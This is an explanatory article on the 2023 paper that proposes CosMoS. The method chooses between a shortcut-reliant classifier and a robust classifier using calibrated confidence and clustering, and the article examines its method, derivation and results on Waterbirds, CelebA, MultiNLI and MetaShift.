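# Annie S. Chen and colleagues on confidence-based model selection under subpopulation shift

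## Why keep a model that relies on shortcuts

*Confidence-Based Model Selection*, released in June 2023, is a machine learning paper about classifiers used on a different mix of cases from the one they were trained on. Annie S. Chen, Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University wrote it with Amrith Setlur of Carnegie Mellon University and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that a classifier that relies on superficial cues is worth keeping beside one that relies on them less, if there is a way to choose between the two for each input. Their method, CosMoS (COnfidence-baSed MOdel Selection), uses the models' own confidence to choose. They also presented the work, under a slightly different subtitle, at a workshop on distribution shift at NeurIPS 2023.

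Chen did a PhD in computer science at Stanford under Finn and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Chen's earlier research includes one of the standard methods for training classifiers not to rely on superficial cues. This makes the 2023 paper somewhat more interesting, because it examines that method's drawbacks.

### Shortcut features and robust training

Suppose most cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. A classifier can then score well by checking the ground and hardly looking at the animal. The background is a shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data, but the link can change later, and the classifier will get a cow on a beach wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many such failures. One pneumonia detector had learned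 to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, helped by a metal token visible on the scan. It got reasonable results from that hospital's pneumonia rate while learning little about pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues thought it clear that "shortcut learning is to be avoided", and Chen and colleagues set out to question this view.

Ordinary training naturally leads models to rely on shortcuts. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard procedure, picks the model parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples, so a rule that works for 95% of them scores well even if it fails badly on the rest. Seeing the failure requires dividing the data into groups, usually by label and shortcut feature together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a benchmark for this purpose, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs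 of birds onto new backgrounds. In the majority groups, where the shortcut gives the right answer, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. These groups contain 95% of the training images of each kind of bird. The minority groups are landbirds over water and waterbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

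Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced with Chen as a joint first author, raises that figure by training two models in succession. The first is an ERM model trained for a limited number of passes. Because a model stopped early tends to have learned little besides the shortcut, minority examples are overrepresented among the training examples it gets wrong. Waterbirds over land were about 16 times as common among these errors as in the training data. The second model trains on the full data, with every example the first model got wrong repeated many times. JTT needs no group labels for the training examples, but it does need them on a smaller validation set to choose settings such as the number of passes and repetitions. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

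The other robust method in the 2023 paper, LISA, changes the training examples. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, blend pairs of images with a random weight λ. The new input is λ times one image plus (1 − λ) times the other, and the labels are blended in the same proportion. Blending two waterbirds on different backgrounds gives an image with one label and a mixed background. Blending a waterbird and a landbird on the same background gives a mixed label and an unchanged background. Both kinds of pair make the background a poor guide to the label. Unlike JTT, LISA requires the background (the "domain") of each training image to be known. Finn is an author of both methods.

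### What changes and what stays fixed

Chen and colleagues work with subpopulation shift, in which training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions. Each example has an input x, a label y and a hidden index z for the subpopulation it belongs to. The proportions p(z) may change from one test set to the next. Three quantities stay as they were in training:

- p(y), how common each label is
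- p(y|x,z), how likely each label is, given the input and its subpopulation
- p(x|y,z), what inputs look like for a given label and subpopulation

The person using the classifier has no labels for the test data and isn't told which group each example belongs to or how many groups there are.

The proportions of the subpopulations matter even though everything inside each one stays constant. When z is unknown, the best prediction for an input depends on p(y|x), the sum over z of p(y|x,z) p(z|x), and p(z|x) depends on how common each subpopulation is. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal on sand that could equally be a cow or a camel, the two animals are equally common overall, and z records whether animal and background match in the usual way. If 95% of photographs match, the animal is a camel with probability 0.95. If half of them match, the sand provides no evidence about the animal.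 If only 10% match, "cow" is the better answer. This example does not come from the paper, but it supports Chen and colleagues' passing remark that background information can help when the animal is hard to make out.

Some of the experiments depart from this setting because their test sets contain only one group, such as landbirds over water. Every bird in such a set has the same label, so p(y) has certainly changed. CosMoS uses no group labels when it chooses between models, but Chen and colleagues took their JTT settings from the earlier paper, where Liu and colleagues had tuned them with group labels on the validation set. The robust model in the pair is hard to train without group labels. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used none at any stage in *Change is Hard*, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.2%, against 69.1% for ERM.

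### The argument for two models

Chen and colleagues argue that robust training makes a model somewhat less accurate on the majority groups, because it discourages the model from using a cue that is usually right for them. Whoever deploys the model does not know how large those groups will be in future data, so choosing a single classifier means guessing the mix of groups. They propose treating the robust classifier and the one that relies on shortcuts as experts on different inputs, and using each where it is strong.

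Chen and colleagues support the premise with a comparison on Waterbirds. The training shares below follow from how Sagawa and colleagues built the dataset, and the accuracies, in percent, come from Chen and colleagues.

| Group | Share of training data | Shortcut classifier (ERM) | Robust classifier (JTT) | ERM minus JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land (majority) | 73.0% | 96.74 | 92.99 | +3.75 |
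| Waterbird over water (majority) | 22.0% | 99.24 | 95.36 | +3.88 |
| Landbird over water (minority) | 3.8% | 76.09 | 86.77 | −10.68 |
| Waterbird over land (minority) | 1.2% | 76.82 | 87.55 | −10.73 |

ERM is nearly four points more accurate on each majority group and almost eleven points less accurate on each minority group. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, since the largest spread reported for these accuracies is 1.46 points.

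Which model has the higher average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Chen and colleagues report 97.5% for ERM and 94.9% for JTT, but these are weighted averages. The custom on Waterbirds, following Sagawa and colleagues, is to weight each group by its share of the training data, which gives the majority groups 95% of the weight. With the four groups weighted equally, JTT leads with 90.7% to ERM's 87.2%. If the two majority groups are equal in size, and the two minority groups are too, ERM leads only when majority examples make up more than about 74% of the test data. That is a fairly demanding condition, though the training data easily meet it.

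The paper may have swapped its two majority-group rows. Liu and colleagues reported the opposite order, with ERM at 99.3% on landbirds over land and 96.3% on waterbirds over water, and weighting the groups by their training shares gives the printed average of 97.5% only if the two ERM figures are swapped. The argument holds either way, since ERM leads on both groups by about the same margin.

More importantly, this ERM model is rather good. Its worst-group accuracy is 76.09%, compared with 72.6% in Liu and colleagues, 63.7% in Yao and colleagues, and 60.0% for the standard training run in Sagawa and colleagues. If its accuracy on both minority groups were 60%, majority examples would have to make up about 88% of the test data before the shortcut classifier became the better single choice.

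A user who doesn't know the future mix of groups could still keep just one model, the one that does best on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues show why: the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures of the groups equals the loss on the worst group, so a model that does well there has a guarantee for every mixture. By that criterion JTT beats ERM, 86.77% to 76.09%, and there is no reason to keep ERM. Many researchers still use this criterion. *ProME* (2026), for example, targets worst-group accuracy and includes Waterbirds among its examples. Chen and colleagues instead want high accuracy on every group, and a guarantee about the worst group is of little use to someone whose data come mostly from the majority. Yang and colleagues give an independent reason to look beyond the worst group. Across their benchmark, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case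 precision, meaning that for some class, a smaller share of the model's predictions of that class were correct. They single out medical diagnosis as a field where this is alarming.

Chen and colleagues also appeal to research on human judgment, where a quick rule of thumb sometimes works better than a full analysis. They cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 article on heuristics and biases and a 2011 review by Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier. Gigerenzer has long defended simple rules as accurate in the right environment, whereas Tversky and Kahneman are best known for studying the systematic errors such rules produce. The analogy fits reasonably well, since a background cue also works in one environment and misleads in another, but it doesn't help identify which environment one is in.

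### Where the argument is weaker

Robust training may not have to reduce average accuracy as much as the comparison with JTT suggests. In 2021 Liu and colleagues, including Chen, called JTT's loss "only a modest drop". It was 4.2 points of average accuracy over four datasets, but 7.6 points on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Other robust methods lose less. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the training data, reached 96.6% average and 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in one of Sagawa and colleagues' set-ups, where their standard ERM model averaged 97.3%. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examined a technique that needs less computation because it refits only the final layer of a trained network, and found average accuracy generally similar to ERM's on four benchmarks including Waterbirds.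 Part of the loss in the table is therefore probably specific to JTT, and a shortcut classifier would contribute less alongside a better robust model.

Chen and colleagues themselves write that their method should not be applied where the shortcut corresponds to a protected attribute such as race, gender or age. Yet one of their four benchmarks is CelebA, where the task is to say whether a person is blond and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and the ERM model in Liu and colleagues recognised only 47.2% of blond men as blond. Some of the evidence for the method therefore comes from the kind of case they exclude, although testing a method on a standard benchmark is not the same as recommending it for that purpose, and misclassifying a celebrity's hair colour harms nobody. The exclusion is also awkward to follow in practice, because users must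 know what the shortcut is, and the method is meant for people who do not know what the groups are.

The accuracies in the table show that the two models have different strengths on groups that the experimenters can see. They don't show that anyone can tell from a photograph which model to trust, and this is the largest gap between the table and the conclusion. Someone who always knew the group could use ERM on the majority and JTT on the minority and get an equally weighted average of 92.6%, about two points better than JTT alone. But a Waterbirds group is a combination of bird and background, so anyone who knows the group already knows the bird. The same difficulty arises with single images. Since there are only two possible labels, the choice of model matters only when the models disagree, and choosing a model then also determines the label.

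Any workable selector therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, and Chen and colleagues use confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own prediction. It is not obvious that this should work, because in Yang and colleagues' analysis, a spurious correlation in the training data inflates a model's confidence in the label that usually goes with the cue. A shortcut classifier may thus be highly confident in the wrong label for a duck in a forest. An article from the Stanford AI Lab describes a related problem with classifiers that answer only when their confidence is high enough. Raising the threshold increases average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups where the models have picked up spurious correlations.

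## How the method chooses a model

CosMoS takes classifiers that are already trained and assigns one to each test input. In Algorithm 1, Chen and colleagues calibrate the models, measure each model's confidence on every test input, group similar inputs into clusters, and assign each cluster to the model that is most confident on it overall. A simpler variant skips the clustering and uses the most confident model for each input. Neither variant trains the classifiers further.

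### Calibration

The final layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. These probabilities are often too high. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a model perfectly calibrated if its confidence always matches how often it is right, so that 80 out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. In most of the networks they examined, confidence and accuracy differed by 4 to 10 percentage points.

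Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities by dividing all its logits by a single number α, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. In a two-class problem with logits 4 apart, confidence is 0.98 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 2 and 0.73 at α = 4. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's predictions don't change. The correction is crude, but it can work well. On photographs of 200 bird species, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error of a ResNet-50, a common image network, from 9.19% to 1.85%. Waterbirds draws on the same collection of photographs, and Chen and colleagues also use ResNet-50 for images.

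To choose the temperature, Chen and colleagues use the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ P(j) · |o_j − e_j|, summed over bins j = 1 to 10

Here P(j) is the share of predictions in bin j, o_j is the fraction of them that are correct, and e_j is their mean confidence. A bin with 20% of the predictions, a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 75% adds 0.02 to the total. Chen and colleagues compute this error for each model on labelled held-out source data, at every temperature from 0.25 to 15 in steps of 0.25, and note the lowest value. (Guo and colleagues fit the temperature by likelihood instead.)

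Chen and colleagues then find the model whose lowest error is the highest, and set every other model to the temperature that brings its error closest to that figure. If one model can't get below 4%, they deliberately raise the error of a model that could reach 1% to near 4%. This is presumably meant to make the models' confidences comparable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a related reason for ordinary temperature scaling, which is that it normalizes confidence that would otherwise obscure comparisons between models.

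Equal calibration errors don't guarantee comparable confidences, because ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Suppose two models are both right 85% of the time, one always with confidence 0.90 and the other always with 0.80. Both have an error of 0.05, but CosMoS would always prefer the overconfident one. The matching step can create this situation, because moving the temperature in either direction from its best value tends to raise the error, and the rule doesn't specify which direction to move it. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* how to split one kind of calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence, and matching the two parts separately might avoid the problem. They also note that binned estimates like ECE tend to be too high and require choosing the number of bins.

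The choice of held-out source data may matter more. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set by background, so it doesn't have the training mix. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), 599 of its 1,199 images belong to minority groups. JTT is more accurate than ERM on such a set, but less accurate on data with the training mix. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy on the calibration data, so calibration would tend to favour JTT in later comparisons if it used the balanced set, and ERM if it used data with the training mix. Chen and colleagues say only that the data were held out from the source distribution, so it is unclear which kind they used.

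A model can be perfectly calibrated on the source data overall and still be badly calibrated within a group. For example, a hypothetical classifier might always have a confidence of 0.90 but an accuracy of 92% on the majority and 52% on the minority. If the majority makes up 95% of the data, overall accuracy is 90% and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence on minority inputs is 38 points too high. Chen and colleagues' reasoning requires models that are calibrated "for each test input", which is a stronger condition. They acknowledge that calibration is difficult and that confidence may be unreliable when the test data differ from the training data, but they found temperature scaling good enough for their experiments.

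### Confidence and clusters

After calibration, the confidence of model f_i on input x is its largest softmax probability:

C(x, f_i) = max over y of p(y | f_i(x)/α_i)

The paper prints "arg max" here, which would return the class with the largest probability. The later steps need the probability itself because they average it.

Computing confidence requires no labels and no access to the models' weights. The models' output probabilities are enough, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant that the softmax cancels. CosMoS could therefore combine models that run on someone else's servers, if they return a probability for every class.

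Chen and colleagues expect confidence on a single input to be noisy, so they average it over similar inputs. They group the inputs with K-means, a standard clustering procedure that starts with k points as centres, assigns every input to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They set k to the number of test inputs divided by 50, so clusters average 50 inputs but vary in size. The full Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images, which makes about 116 clusters, while a test set of only its 642 waterbirds over land makes about 13. They did not tune the value of 50, but they did test the effect of other values.

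The paper is inconsistent about what K-means clusters. The main text refers to logits, but Algorithm 1 and the appendix refer to embeddings, the longer lists of numbers a network uses to represent an input internally. According to the appendix, the embeddings come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or, for text, from the pretrained language model BERT.

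A shortcut classifier that mistakes a duck in a forest for a landbird may give it much the same logits as a landbird in a forest, so clustering on those logits would tend to put the two birds together. An embedding from a network that learned to recognise many kinds of object is more likely to separate them. Chen and colleagues probably used embeddings, since the appendix shows a plot of them for Waterbirds. The clusters in that plot mostly correspond to single groups.

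The method then assigns each cluster to the model with the highest mean confidence on it, and that model classifies every input in the cluster. This requires a batch of test inputs, and the prediction for one photograph can depend on which other photographs are in the batch. Classifying photographs one at a time would require either the per-input variant or clusters from an earlier batch.

### The formal intuition

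Chen and colleagues also give a more formal argument, which they present as intuition and which makes stronger assumptions than they think the method needs in practice. In plain steps:

1. Each base model is the best one for some subpopulation z. Anyone who knew the z of an input would know which model to use.
2. Nobody knows z, and the test data have no labels that might help to infer it. Give each test input x an estimated label ŷ, called a pseudo-label.
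3. Choose the probabilities p(z|x) that make the pseudo-labels as likely as possible. This means maximizing the sum, over all inputs, of log p(ŷ|x), where p(ŷ|x) is the average of p(ŷ|x,z) weighted by p(z|x). For an input on its own, the best choice puts all the weight on the z whose model gives ŷ the highest probability.
4. Assume that inputs close to each other have nearly the same p(z|x). Every input in a cluster can then share one z, and Chen and colleagues choose the z with the largest sum of p(ŷ|x,z) over the cluster.
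5. If ŷ is each model's own prediction, that sum is the model's total confidence on the cluster, which gives the rule in Algorithm 1.

Chen and colleagues relate confidence to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, entropy is highest when both have probability 0.5 and falls to zero as confidence approaches 1, so preferring low entropy on an input means preferring high confidence. Their objective adds the entropies of the predictions to a penalty for assigning different models to different inputs. The penalty is infinite for two inputs in the same cluster and zero for inputs in different clusters, so each cluster gets one model, chosen independently of the other clusters. They call this smoothed entropy minimization.

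Step 4 doesn't quite follow from step 3, because maximum likelihood can favor splitting a cluster's weight between models. Suppose a cluster has two inputs, whose pseudo-labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under one model and 0.1 and 0.9 under the other. Putting all the weight on either model gives a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even if each cluster must use a single model, maximum likelihood compares products of probabilities, while Algorithm 1 compares sums. A model with confidences 0.99 and 0.51 has a higher mean than one with 0.74 and 0.74, but a lower product. The mean is still a reasonable rule of thumb, but the derivation doesn't show whether it is the best choice.

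A more worrying problem is that the objective doesn't use the true labels. A model can have low entropy because it is right or because it is confidently wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that the assignment is only as good as the pseudo-labels, and their argument assumes that calibration provides a reliable signal.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, one cluster contains four photographs of waterbirds over land. The shortcut model predicts "landbird" for all four, while the robust model correctly predicts "waterbird".

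| Photograph | Shortcut model's confidence (wrong) | Robust model's confidence (right) | Per-input choice | Cluster choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.82 | Right | Right |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | Right | Right |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.79 | | |

The per-input variant gets three of the four photographs right. It fails on the first, where the shortcut model is unusually confident. The cluster variant compares 0.69 with 0.79, uses the robust model for all of them and gets all four right.

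Now suppose the shortcut model is confidently wrong every time, at 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.86. Its mean rises to 0.89, and both the cluster variant and the per-input variant get all four photographs wrong. If the last of those confidences drops to 0.74, the per-input variant gets that photograph right, but the shortcut model's mean is still 0.86 and the cluster variant gets all four wrong. Averaging over 50 inputs shrinks independent random errors in confidence by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50. It doesn't reduce an error that all the inputs share, and a misleading background is likely to cause that kind of error.

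The per-input rule has a close parallel in psychology. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had worked separately and took the more confident person's answer to each question. Koriat first rescaled the confidence ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, which serves much the same purpose as calibrating the models. When the task was to find an odd item in one of two displays, the combined answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. But confidence went with the popular answer whether or not it was correct, so on other visual questions, which most people got wrong, the combined answers were right only 19.9% of the time, against 26.6% for the better member and 25.2% for the worse one.

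Another weakness of the cluster variant is that its average includes inputs on which the models agree, where the choice between them makes no difference. Suppose the models agree on 40 of the 50 photographs in a cluster, with confidence 0.97 for the shortcut model and 0.90 for the robust one. On the other 10 they disagree, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.80 respectively. The shortcut model has the higher mean, 0.896 to 0.880, so the method selects it for the whole cluster, even though it is much less confident on the 10 disputed photographs. Averaging over only the disputed inputs would reverse the choice and might be a better rule, although it would leave fewer inputs to average over.

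### Per-input choice and averaging

With two models and two classes, the per-input variant always makes the same prediction as an ensemble that averages the two models' calibrated logits. Chen and colleagues don't mention this, but the proof is short. Let a model's margin m be its calibrated logit for "waterbird" minus its calibrated logit for "landbird". The model predicts "waterbird" when m is positive, and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|)), which increases with the absolute value of m. The more confident model is therefore the one whose margin is larger in absolute value. Averaging the logits gives a margin of (m₁ + m₂)/2. If the two margins have the same sign, every rule gives the same answer. If they have opposite signs, the larger one determines the sign of the average. With margins of +2.0 and −1.2, for example, the models' confidences are 0.88 and 0.77, the margins sum to +0.8, and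 both methods predict "waterbird". (An exact tie is the only exception.)

Averaging the probabilities gives the same prediction too. Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, and Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved that the arithmetic and geometric means lead to the same decision when, and only when, there are two classifiers and two classes.

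Cicconet (2013), in *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems*, derives the closely related rule of multiplying the models' outputs by assuming that the classes are equally common and that the pieces of evidence are independent once the class is known. Neither assumption is realistic on Waterbirds, where about 77% of the training images show landbirds and both models started from the same pretraining and learned from the same photographs. Choosing the more confident model may still work well there, but this derivation doesn't justify it.

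The equivalence between choosing the most confident model for each input and averaging the logits can fail with a third model. If the margins are +2.0, −1.2 and −1.2, the most confident model predicts "waterbird", but the margins sum to −0.4, so the ensemble predicts "landbird". The equivalence can also fail with three classes, as in MultiNLI, the language benchmark Chen and colleagues use. They describe their logit ensemble as averaging "the three models", but just before that they list only two, ERM and "either JTT or LISA". The ensemble and the per-input variant have identical average scores on Waterbirds and MetaShift, another image benchmark, which is consistent with an ensemble of two models.

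Because of this equivalence, calibration affects the per-input variant only through the ratio of the two models' temperatures. A higher temperature shrinks a model's logits, which reduces its weight in the average. Doubling both temperatures changes no prediction in this variant, but in the cluster variant it can change which model has the higher mean confidence.

Any advantage of CosMoS over an ensemble of the same two calibrated models must therefore come from the clusters. This makes sense because, with two classes, choosing between models that disagree on an input is as hard as classifying it. Clustering helps by pooling evidence from about 50 inputs, and the embeddings add information about which inputs are alike, which the ensemble doesn't use directly. However, every input in a cluster gets the same model. If a cluster contains only waterbirds over land, JTT is usually the better choice,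 but choosing it means misclassifying any photograph that only the ERM model classifies correctly.

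## What the experiments found

On three image datasets, the cluster variant of CosMoS was more accurate than every alternative Chen and colleagues tried, though its lead in average accuracy was only about one percentage point. On a text dataset, it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary ensemble.

### Datasets and measures

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
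| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds over water, landbirds over land | Waterbirds over land, landbirds over water |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | Blond women, non-blond men | Blond men, non-blond women |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither (neutral) | Negation words in the second sentence | Contradiction with negation, the other two labels without | Contradiction without negation, the other two labels with |
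| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Surroundings | None defined: the two groups are cats and dogs on shelves | None defined |

The image models are ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the MultiNLI models start from BERT. Contradictions in MultiNLI often contain one of the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". An ERM model trained by Liu and colleagues correctly classified 94.5% of contradictions with a negation word, but only 67.9% of neutral pairs with one.

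A minority group can be large. Non-blond women count as a minority group in CelebA because the shortcut misleads there, but they are the largest group in the training data, with 71,629 examples listed by Yao and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' ERM model classified 95.1% of them correctly, and its serious failures were on blond men.

MetaShift tests models on groups that don't appear in training, so it isn't subpopulation shift as Chen and colleagues define it. The training photographs show cats on sofas and beds, and dogs with cabinets and beds, while the test photographs show 235 cats and 306 dogs on shelves. This version is also the mildest of the four that Yao and colleagues used. Their ERM model scored 80.1% on it and 33.2% on the hardest version, whose training photographs show dogs on beaches and surfboards.

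For each dataset, Chen and colleagues built seven mixtures in which majority groups supply 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100% of the examples. They also tested each group alone. That gives 11 test sets each for Waterbirds and CelebA and 13 for MultiNLI. They ran everything with five random seeds and reported two measures. The first is average accuracy over all the test sets. The second, average regret, uses only the single-group sets:

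average regret = (1/G) Σ (a_g − b_g), summed over the G groups

Here a_g is the method's accuracy on group g, and b_g is the accuracy of the best base classifier on g. On Waterbirds, for example, JTT trails ERM by 3.75 and 3.88 points on the two majority groups and leads on the other two, so its average regret would be −1.91 if these were the only two base classifiers. A method that always used the best base classifier for each group would score zero. CosMoS could in principle score above zero, because it can use different models for different members of a group.

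### Main results

Each cell gives average accuracy and then average regret.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.22 / −5.94 | 79.38 / −16.00 | 81.36 / −0.80 | 82.41 / −3.05 |
| JTT | 90.71 / −2.50 | 84.91 / −9.92 | 80.71 / −1.43 | – |
| LISA | 87.22 / −5.94 | 89.88 / −6.00 | – | 82.30 / −3.19 |
| Ensemble, averaged logits | 90.36 / −2.81 | 87.15 / −7.89 | 81.98 / −0.22 | 82.56 / −2.87 |
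| Ensemble, averaged weights | 50.00 / −43.17 | 50.00 / −45.22 | 81.58 / −0.45 | 79.57 / −5.57 |
| CosMoS, per input | 90.36 / −2.81 | 88.07 / −7.03 | 81.93 / −0.26 | 82.56 / −2.87 |
| CosMoS, clusters | 91.72 / −0.74 | 90.96 / −1.50 | 81.62 / −0.58 | 83.78 / −1.49 |

The best single model is JTT on Waterbirds, LISA on CelebA and ERM on the other two datasets. This supports keeping several models, since someone without test labels wouldn't know which to pick.

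The cluster variant's regret is closer to zero than the best single model's by 1.8 points on Waterbirds, 4.5 on CelebA and 1.6 on MetaShift. Its average accuracy is 1.0 to 1.2 points above the best alternative on each dataset. The accuracy lead on Waterbirds is fairly secure, with standard errors of 0.19 for the cluster variant and 0.22 for JTT. The other two leads are less secure. On CelebA the lead over LISA is 1.1 points, and LISA's standard error alone is 0.63. On MetaShift the lead over the logit ensemble is 1.2 points, with standard errors of 0.40 and 0.54. A seed-by-seed comparison might give clearer answers, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. The MetaShift groups are also so small that the method makes only about five or six cluster assignments in each.

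The per-input variant, which relies on confidence on individual images, does less well. It is slightly worse than the robust model JTT on Waterbirds and 1.8 points worse than another robust model, LISA, on CelebA. Most of the benefit therefore comes from clustering.

Its scores match the logit ensemble's on Waterbirds and MetaShift, as expected, but differ by almost a point on CelebA. That could happen if Chen and colleagues combined all three base classifiers on CelebA, or if they averaged logits without calibrating them first.

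On MultiNLI the cluster variant's regret is −0.58, compared with −0.22 for the logit ensemble. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the clusters, which didn't bring members of the same group together. This is plausible, since a MultiNLI group depends on one small word and on how two sentences relate, while BERT embeddings may mostly reflect what the sentences are about. There was also little to gain, because even a perfect choice of model for each group would have improved on ERM by only 0.8 points. The differences are within the noise, but the better variant depends on whether the clusters match the groups, and a user without group labels can't easily check that.

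### Why averaging the weights failed

Averaging the models' weights, unlike averaging their logits, produces a single network that takes less compute to run than an ensemble. Chen and colleagues' weight-averaged network fell to exactly 50% on Waterbirds and CelebA with every seed. A network that gives the same answer for every image would also score 50%, because that answer is right for two of the four groups.

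Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain when such averages work. For two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of the averaged network exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The guarantee is strong only when the networks are close together. Starting from the same pretrained network usually helps, partly because it keeps the hidden units matched. Two networks trained from scratch may compute the same feature in different units, so averaging them blends unrelated features. The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) fit this account: averaging separately pretrained models gave close to random performance, while averaging worked slightly better than ensembling in continued pretraining.

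But Chen and colleagues' image models all started from the same ImageNet weights, so something else must have gone wrong. One likely cause is that the models were then trained very differently. In Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds settings, which Chen and colleagues reused, ERM's learning rate was 100 times JTT's, and JTT's penalty on large weights was 10,000 times ERM's. Training could last 300 passes through the data. *Model soups* (2022), which introduced the kind of averaging that Chen and colleagues imitated, notes that models fine-tuned at a high learning rate ended up far from their starting point, and its selection procedure often rejected them.

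The models also rely on different features. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on small photographs, some with an added box whose position indicated the label, and compared networks that used the box with networks that ignored it. The straight line between the weights of two such networks passed through a region of high loss, even after their hidden units were matched, though the researchers could find curved paths that avoided it. Averaging two networks' weights gives the midpoint of that straight line. A model that uses the background and a model that mostly ignores it are a similar pair.

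Some of the damage may have been repairable. Song and Zheng describe how averaging can distort the typical size and spread of signals inside a network, and how renormalizing them can help. Chen and colleagues don't mention trying this. On MultiNLI, where Liu and colleagues' settings allow at most five passes through the data, the weight ensemble worked well and scored slightly above ERM. But it was a very weak competitor on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the logit ensemble is the more useful comparison.

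### How large the improvement is

Chen and colleagues claim in both the paper's abstract and the workshop abstract that their method has 2–5% lower average regret than robust models alone or other ways of combining models. The figure is in percentage points and roughly fits the image datasets, where the cluster variant's regret is 1.8, 4.5 and 1.7 points closer to zero than that of the best robust model. Its improvement over the logit ensemble ranges from 1.4 points on MetaShift to 6.4 on CelebA. The claim doesn't fit MultiNLI, where the cluster variant is 0.2 points better than ERM and 0.4 points worse than the logit ensemble.

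The way Chen and colleagues measured regret may also make the cluster variant look better than it is. In a single-group test set, such as one containing only blond men, every cluster contains only that group, however badly K-means separates groups. The method then only has to identify which model is more confident on that group overall. In a mixture, K-means has to separate the groups, and the method uses one model for everyone in a cluster that combines them. This may explain why the method improves regret by 4.5 points on CelebA but accuracy by only 1.1, since most of the test sets used to measure accuracy are mixtures.

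A rough calculation supports this reading. If the weight ensemble always gives the same answer, its accuracy averages 50% over the four groups. Adding its regret to that 50% gives the average accuracy of the best base classifier for each group, which is 93.17% on Waterbirds and 95.22% on CelebA. Subtracting any other method's regret from these figures gives its average accuracy on the single-group sets. Its average on the seven mixtures can then be calculated if all 11 test sets count equally.

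| Dataset and method | Single-group sets | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Waterbirds, CosMoS with clusters | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| CelebA, LISA | 89.2 | 90.3 |
| CelebA, CosMoS with clusters | 93.7 | 89.4 |

The CelebA estimates could easily be off by a point, because LISA treats each image separately and its two figures should have been nearly equal. Even so, the cluster variant probably had little or no advantage over LISA on the CelebA mixtures, while on Waterbirds it still led JTT by about 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues report that it beat the best individual classifier on some mixtures, which is consistent with these averages. Someone who expects mixed data should probably count on the smaller gains.

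In all four datasets, the single-group sets violate Chen and colleagues' assumption that label frequencies stay fixed, and the mixtures probably do too. Always giving the same answer would average 50% on the Waterbirds mixtures only if waterbirds and landbirds were equally common in them, whereas about 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The formal argument for CosMoS therefore doesn't cover most of these tests, although the method still did well in them.

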